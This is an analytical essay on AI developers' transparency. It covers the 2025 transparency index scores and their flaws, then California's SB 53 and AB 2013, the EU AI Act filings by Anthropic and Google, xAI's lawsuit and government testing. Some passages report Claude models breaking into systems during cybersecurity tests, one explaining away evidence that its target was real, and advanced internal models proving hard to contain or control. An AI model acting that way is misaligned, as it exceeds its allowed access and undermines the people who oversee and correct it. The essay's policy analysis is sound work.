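Companies disclosed least about the size and contents of their training data, where eight of the thirteen scored zero. They also disclosed little about computing power and how people use their models. They did much better on rules for users, which they have to publish to enforce.

Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI all scored zero on information about the model, a topic with four indicators. To get the point for the most basic one, a company must disclose all five of the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. Anyone who uses Gemini can find out that it accepts images, but Google does not disclose its size and so does not get the point. For the other three, a company must describe the architecture in detail, name any models that its model derives from, and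 give the time and computing power the model needs to do a specified task. OpenAI had already refused to disclose GPT-4's size and architecture in 2023.

Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM put the total for a small model, Granite 3 8B, at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and only $2 million for the final pretraining run. Outsiders would find such figures very hard to estimate.

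Twelve of the thirteen companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. OpenAI had reported such overlap for the exams it gave GPT-4, so it is able to measure and disclose it.

Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google's model card came out weeks after the model, and that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

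### Why the largest developers are in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked between fourth and ninth, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on AI safety and security. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. They also considered whether the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but knew of no evidence that it does.

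Their explanation is plausible, but the scores would look much the same if no company cared about its rank. The five do considerably worse than the others on what went into their models, where they have the most valuable secrets and, in several cases, face copyright lawsuits. They do slightly better on what happens after release, because large companies have staff to write policies and many of the index's points are for policies. Together, these differences produce a middling total. One could test the theory about ranks by looking at which disclosures companies add after seeing their provisional scores. If a company mainly wants to avoid embarrassment, it should try hardest when it is close to the bottom.

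OpenAI and Anthropic are especially alike, with the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic earned thirteen of the remaining fifteen points. OpenAI earned the other two, for its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) and its policy on keeping and deleting data. Amazon and Google have similar totals, but ten of the points went only to Google and eight only to Amazon.

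IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly every question, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so without giving up much to rivals. None of the top three scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, competes to build the most capable model, and the recipe for a $10 million model is worth much less to a rival than the recipe for GPT.

### How much of the fall is real

The drop from 58 to just under 41 attracted most of the attention. Much of it came from the researchers changing which companies they scored, the questions they used and the way they gathered information, all in the same year, rather than from companies becoming more secretive.

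The effect of changing the companies is fairly easy to estimate. Nine companies were in both editions. Writer gained 16 points and IBM 31. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, while AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten. Together that is a net loss of about 50 points:

50 ÷ 9 ≈ 5.6 points per company

The nine companies scored in both editions fell by five or six points on average, about a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average. Most of the rest comes from changes in which companies were scored. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, against 49 for the nine. The top scorer of 2024, with 85 points, was not in the 2025 edition.

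Even five or six points may overstate the change, because the questions became harder. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine were unchanged. In 2024 a company could get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same things in both years could easily have lost points.

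How the researchers gathered information also matters. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of this gap is probably genuine, since a secretive company is less likely to volunteer. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or terms of use, where it should make little difference who writes the report. Companies that wrote their own averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others 3.5, which is about a quarter lower, compared with more than half lower on the full index. Six indicators are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the method itself considerably lowers non-participants' scores. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

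The same problem affects the rise from 37 to 58 the year before. In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The public did gain new information, but largely because the researchers asked companies for it.

Comparing 2023 with 2025 avoids some of these difficulties. Six companies were in every edition:

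| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change from 2023 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | +41 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 | −29 |

All six companies' scores fell in the last year, but their average rose from 36 to 43 over the two years. Anthropic's rise is probably the most reliable figure in the table, because the researchers compiled its information themselves in both 2023 and 2025, and the later questions were stricter. The drops in OpenAI's and Meta's scores are also convincing, because both companies wrote their own reports in 2025, which should have raised their scores.

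Some individual answers also got worse. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Its GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated systems catch people who break its rules and what happens to them, while the o3 card gives much less detail. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens. These are real regressions, but Wan and colleagues chose them as examples. They do not give a tally of all nine companies on the nine unchanged indicators, which would be better evidence.

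In its report, Anthropic gives the same reason for withholding information on 27 indicators, that the information is proprietary and secrecy protects its competitive advantage. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30, and sometimes cited security, arguing for instance that details of training data help attackers to poison it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, offers a more innocent explanation, that companies release models faster than they can document them. This may account for some late or thin system cards, but it is a poor explanation for information that companies say they withheld to protect trade secrets or security.

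### Do the scores agree with the paper counts?

The labs' transparency scores mostly don't match how much they publish. The table compares the scores with the two counts discussed earlier, one of papers on generative AI and one of everything the labs list on their websites.

| Lab | Index score | Generative AI papers | Items on own website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 62 | 86 |
| Google | 41 | 969 | 233 |
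| OpenAI | 35 | 64 | 59 |

Google is far ahead in both counts but five points behind Anthropic in the index. Anthropic and OpenAI are effectively tied in the first count. The website tally is closer to the index's ranking, since OpenAI is last in both. Three companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and the counts cover several years while the index scores one model per company.

The disagreement arises because the index gives Google no credit for a paper on protein folding or for a new training method that it tried on an old model. Google loses points for not disclosing Gemini's size and for publishing a risk report late, and papers on other subjects don't make up for that. The index also rewards disclosures that no scholarly database would list. Anthropic earned 60% of the points on how people use its model, while Google earned none. Anthropic's score was helped by analyses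 of a million conversations with Claude and of the work people do with it.

The index has also led companies to disclose more, which counting papers does not do. Sixteen companies had voluntarily committed to the Biden administration to protect their model weights from theft, but an earlier study found that eleven of them had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of thirteen companies described their security measures, and some did so for the first time because the researchers had asked.

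### What the index gets wrong

The index gives every indicator the same weight, which is simple but hard to defend. Publishing a change log earns one point, and so does testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Every company got the point for the change log, but only four got the point for testing. The choice of weights can also determine which lab ranks higher. On the ten indicators about risks and safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI tie with seven points each and Google gets three. On the twelve about acquiring data, Google leads with four, followed by Anthropic with three and OpenAI with one.

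No set of weights would suit everyone, because a novelist wants to know whether a company trained on her books, while a hospital wants to know how often the model makes mistakes. One way to choose weights is to ask people. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asked participants to imagine choosing a model for a chatbot and to rank different kinds of transparency, including information about training data, comparisons with other models and clear statements of what the model should not be used for. Separate scores for builders, users and researchers would probably be more useful than a single total. The published results already give scores by topic, so readers can partly work out such scores themselves.

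The index also scores each company on one flagship model. Mistral lost 37 points partly because the researchers scored an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025. A company could document its flagship carefully and say almost nothing about the cheaper models that most of its customers use. Google's model cards for Gemini Flash, which refer readers back through a chain of earlier cards, would not affect its score if the researchers picked a different Gemini model.

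A third problem is that the researchers score whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. They rely on companies' own documents and leave out press reports, which keeps rumour out of the scores but leaves nothing to check the companies' claims against. In September, for example, Anthropic withdrew the main explanation it had given in its July report on Claude's break-ins. One indicator is whether a company discloses major security incidents. The July report would probably have earned that point as easily as the September one, though it would have misled readers about the cause.

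A university team could not verify all 1,300 answers, but it could check a random sample. For example, it could ask each company for evidence behind five of its answers and publish how many the evidence supported. Companies would not know in advance which five would be checked, so they would have a reason to answer every question carefully.

High scores can also reflect skill at filling in the form. For the first time, the researchers gave companies an example answer to every question, and almost every one of IBM's answers follows the example's format. This is legitimate and makes the answers easier to compare, but as companies learn what earns a point, their scores may rise faster than the public learns about them. The Stanford centres that house the index also have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and state that they did not affect the results.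 Because the reports are public, anyone who suspects favouritism can check each of IBM's 95 points.

For readers worried mainly about dangerous AI, the index's most serious limitation is that it has little to do with how safely companies behave. Seven companies got a point for disclosing what level of risk they would consider unacceptable, and they would keep the point even if they set that level absurdly high or ignored it. A company that published frank test results and then released a dangerous model would outscore a more careful company that published nothing.

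### Two other measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, tries to judge conduct more directly in its AI Safety Index. It asks independent experts to grade companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for keeping very capable AI under control. In its 2025 editions, no company got above a C+ overall or above a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. Anthropic again came first, but OpenAI finished ahead of Google DeepMind, the reverse of their order in the transparency index. That fits the topic scores, where OpenAI does much better than Google on risks and safeguards.

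Letter grades are more subjective than disclosure scores. Two people can usually agree on whether a company has published its model's size, but reasonable experts may differ widely over whether a safety plan deserves a C or a D. The experts also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company may get a bad grade for good work that outsiders haven't seen.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the whole field, measures one part of transparency much more simply, by counting the models that come without their training code. In 2025 this was true of 80 of the 95 notable models, or 84%. The transparency index had a similar result among thirteen companies, of which only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model. The AI Index figure covers far more models and doesn't depend on companies' willingness to fill in a form. But a developer can release its training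 code without saying anything about its data or its safety tests, and very few people could afford to run the code of a frontier model.

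## Disclosure required by law in California and the European Union

IBM could score 95 on the transparency index and xAI 14 because both companies mostly chose what to disclose. Three laws now limit that choice. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, its AB 2013 covers training data, and the European Union's AI Act covers both. All three require developers to publish some information, but SB 53 and the AI Act also let them give a lot of information only to officials.

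### What SB 53 requires

California became the first US state with a law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

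The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, that carry out cyberattacks or commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or that escape their developer's or user's control.

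A large developer has four main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company identifies dangerous abilities, uses outside testers, secures its weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
- It must publish a report no later than it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough.
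- It must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- It must send the same office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

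Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but when they release a model they only have to publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and languages.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is an improvement on ordinary selective publication, where readers often don't know that anything is missing.

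The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

### How much SB 53 adds

California's legislature acknowledged in the law's text that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

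SB 53's clearest contribution is its deadline. A developer that publishes a frontier model's card late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, now risks a penalty. Google's fuller report on Gemini 4 Argon covers the assessments, results and outside testing that SB 53 requires developers to disclose, but earlier criticism of the company may also have prompted it. A company might still try to avoid the deadline by describing an early release as a trial, because giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment under the law.

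The rules on incidents are much weaker than they first appear. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if someone is hurt or killed. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

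Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests probably met none of these conditions. Nobody reported an injury or damage near that scale, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. If so, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report any of the four incidents it described in September 2026.

An incident report to the state would have told the public little, because California's public records law exempts such reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. That annual report could hardly have included Anthropic's account of how Claude Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its target was real.

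### AB 2013 and training data

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI that Californians can use, including systems released as early as 2022, and developers must post new documentation before each release or substantial modification. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law, which requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets and lists twelve things the summary must cover. These include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, whether any of the data is under copyright, and when the developer collected and first used the data.

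*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares what policymakers want from such laws to nutrition labels. Nutrition labels give amounts, but AB 2013 lets companies answer in very general terms. Parker, of the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" or provide a way to enforce compliance. It also sets no penalty.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems together. Anthropic's filing is longer, with a separate answer to each question. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI touched on all twelve subjects but that neither company named a specific dataset. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston examined Anthropic's answers in detail.

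| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied or owns the data? | Broad categories | Broad categories |
| How much data? | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Is any of it under copyright? | It "may be" | It "may" include such material |
| When did the company collect it? | From about 2018 onwards | Varies by model, with a reference to model or system cards |
| When did the company first use it? | 2021 | No date |

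In its filing, OpenAI acknowledged using synthetic data, which it had left out of its answer to the transparency index. It also gave a rough amount of data and a starting date for collection, but it gave a single answer for every system since 2022, so readers can't tell how the data changed between models.

The date of first use is puzzling because OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, so it must have been using datasets before 2021. OpenAI may have meant only the systems that AB 2013 covers, but it doesn't explain this in the filing.

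Anthropic's answers are less useful than their length suggests. They refer readers to its system cards, but Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's latest public model. On whether the data include aggregate consumer information, Anthropic answered that they may, "to the extent such information is present", which would be true of any dataset.

Johnston also thought "billions" greatly understated the amount of data, since Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. In a later filing under European law, Anthropic reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text data for Claude Opus 5, which supports this suspicion. The California filing covers Claude models in general and Opus 5 is newer, but one model generation is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

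Johnston argues that Claude wrote Anthropic's AB 2013 filing, and he bases this mainly on a program that detects AI-written text. Whoever wrote it, the filing omits some of the information the law requires, which is the more serious problem. Johnston still thinks it may be the best among its peers. His comparison covers OpenAI and xAI but not Google, so Google's compliance with the law remains unclear.

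### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret.

xAI objects to California's generative AI training data disclosure law on three constitutional grounds, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It argues that the law takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and is too vague about which datasets it covers and how much detail it requires.

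xAI's property argument is hard to reconcile with its vagueness argument. If a company can comply with a few general paragraphs, as OpenAI apparently believes, it need not reveal any valuable secrets. xAI can reply that nobody knows whether the Attorney General will accept such a disclosure, and that it shouldn't have to risk a lawsuit to find out. But xAI has posted a disclosure too. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups argue that xAI complied without apparent harm and has not shown any concrete burden.

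A broad ruling for xAI on its free-speech argument could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strict a test the judges apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The district court used an intermediate test, and California wants the most lenient one, which requires only that a law be reasonably connected to a legitimate purpose.

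California argues that customers need accurate information to decide what to buy. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports the state, arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require companies to disclose useful facts about commercial products. AI researchers said in another brief that keeping training data secret can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions the model has already seen, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

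These are good reasons for a disclosure law, but a less convincing defence of what companies have disclosed under AB 2013. A customer who reads OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings still can't tell which company's model is more likely to have been trained on a particular test. Johnston complains that the law requires companies to say when they first used a dataset, but not whether it contains dangerous material or benchmark questions.

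On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in July California asked that court to uphold the decision. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the group that organised the supporting brief, told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards the state.

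### What the EU requires

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Different people receive different information:

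| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of training content | The public |
| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on it |
| Technical documentation | The Commission's AI Office, on request |
| Reports of serious incidents with systemic-risk models | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The technical documentation must include the model's architecture, its number of parameters, the computing power used in training, and its known or estimated energy use. OpenAI withheld most of these facts about GPT-4. European officials can now demand them but must protect the company's trade secrets.

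Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those with systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft and attack.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories to that chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model. They publish summaries of those documents only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive information.

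California has stricter rules than the EU on publishing safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks whether or not officials think the public needs them.

### Anthropic's European filing

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July 2026, the day the company released the model in the EU. The Commission's standard form requires more precise information than AB 2013 does, and Anthropic gave more precise answers on it than it had given voluntarily.

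| Subject | What Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily | EU summary for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | No points on the 2025 index for size or contents | More than 10 trillion text tokens and more than 1 billion images |
| Public datasets | Unclear in the index's report on Claude 4 | Common Crawl, plus specialised datasets from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Web crawling | Its own crawler | ClaudeBot, from March 2024 to July 2026 |
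| Data from other companies | Datasets under commercial agreements | Licences from rightsholders, plus other private datasets |
| AI-generated data | "Generated internally" | Partly from Anthropic models that are not on the market |

The voluntary description of outside data comes from Anthropic's privacy pages, which list four broad sources of training data that may contain personal information.

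The European filing also addressed two points Johnston had raised about the California one. Because Claude has a voice mode, he had wondered whether Anthropic trained on audio. Anthropic marked audio "not applicable" for Opus 5, though it used speech-to-text models to produce some of its synthetic data. He had also complained that the California filing didn't mention that the company had bought and scanned large numbers of books, which was already public knowledge. In the European summary, Anthropic acknowledged that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts" but gave no titles or quantities, so authors still can't find out whether their books were included.

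Another new detail is that Anthropic may train on data from employees' use of internal-only versions of its models. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing Claude.

Anthropic was least forthcoming about websites. The Commission's form asks large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content. Anthropic instead described the kinds of sites it used and added that they included "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". A newspaper can't tell from this whether Anthropic used its articles.

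The amounts are also less informative than they look. The highest option for text is "more than 10 trillion" tokens, so a company with 11 trillion would tick the same box as one with 100 trillion.

Anthropic went back to general phrases when it described the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub. This suggests that it gave more detail about Opus 5 because of the legal form, not because it had decided to be more open in general.

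### Google's European filing

Google disclosed much less under the law. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and at least seven related models. It calls the training data a "large-scale, diverse collection", the phrase Google had used in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card more than a year earlier. Google was asked to list large public datasets but gave only sectors, such as education and government. For the dates of its web data collection, it gave the model's knowledge cut-off, January 2025, but no start date.

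Google did add that it uses chats from its Gemini apps and data from its workforce, that it used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data, and that its private datasets cover subjects such as mathematics and scientific reasoning.

The filing also appears to be late. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, but the summary is labelled version 1 and dated 2 July 2026. That was a month before the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking these rules.

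Google argues that disclosing details about training data helps attackers to poison it. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of websites that a company plans to crawl again, since an attacker could plant misleading text there. It is a poor reason to withhold the names of public datasets used in a finished model or the date when collection began. Developers could also give sensitive lists to the regulator and publish the rest.

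### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a company with turnover of $16.3 billion, the revenue figure in Anthropic's prospectus, the maximum would be

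0.03 × $16.3 billion ≈ $489 million

That is almost 500 times the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

The first large test of these powers may concern the 2026 break-ins. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Such plans do not mean that either company broke the law.

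The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the AI Act applies, because some lawyers told The Next Web that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU has strong powers over a model once it is on the market but much weaker ones during the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused trouble.

### Secret testing in the United States

The US government has arranged to see models early without telling the public much about it. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's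 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a full account of how a model assists with a cyberattack could help attackers. But that doesn't justify withholding the general rules, such as which abilities the government tests for and what happens when a model fails.

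Without those rules, outsiders can't judge whether officials treat companies equally or let a dangerous model through. A developer could also tell customers that the government had tested its model, and the customers would not know what the testing involved.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Axios also reported that many employees no longer believed their company's strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

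Most public disclosure duties would never apply to a model that a company kept internal. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer makes a model available to others. AB 2013 applies when Californians can use a system, and the AI Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The AI Act's preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

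The public has mostly learned about unreleased models when companies chose to reveal them. OpenAI's mathematics papers and its joint announcement with Anthropic about cryptography showed that the companies had very capable unreleased systems, but neither disclosure included anything like a system card.

SB 53 partly covers the internal use of models. A developer's published framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. But the framework describes the developer's general approach, while the developer sends its assessments of actual risks to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

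Employees can fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report internally and monthly updates on their reports. These new protections do not cover talking to journalists, so anyone who tells the press about an unreleased model may be taking a considerable risk.

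Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its employees can use such a model to write code, run experiments and train a successor, and a mistake could reach systems outside the company before customers see the model. California could require companies to publish a version of their internal-use summaries, with the same right to redact trade secrets and security details that they already have when they release a model.
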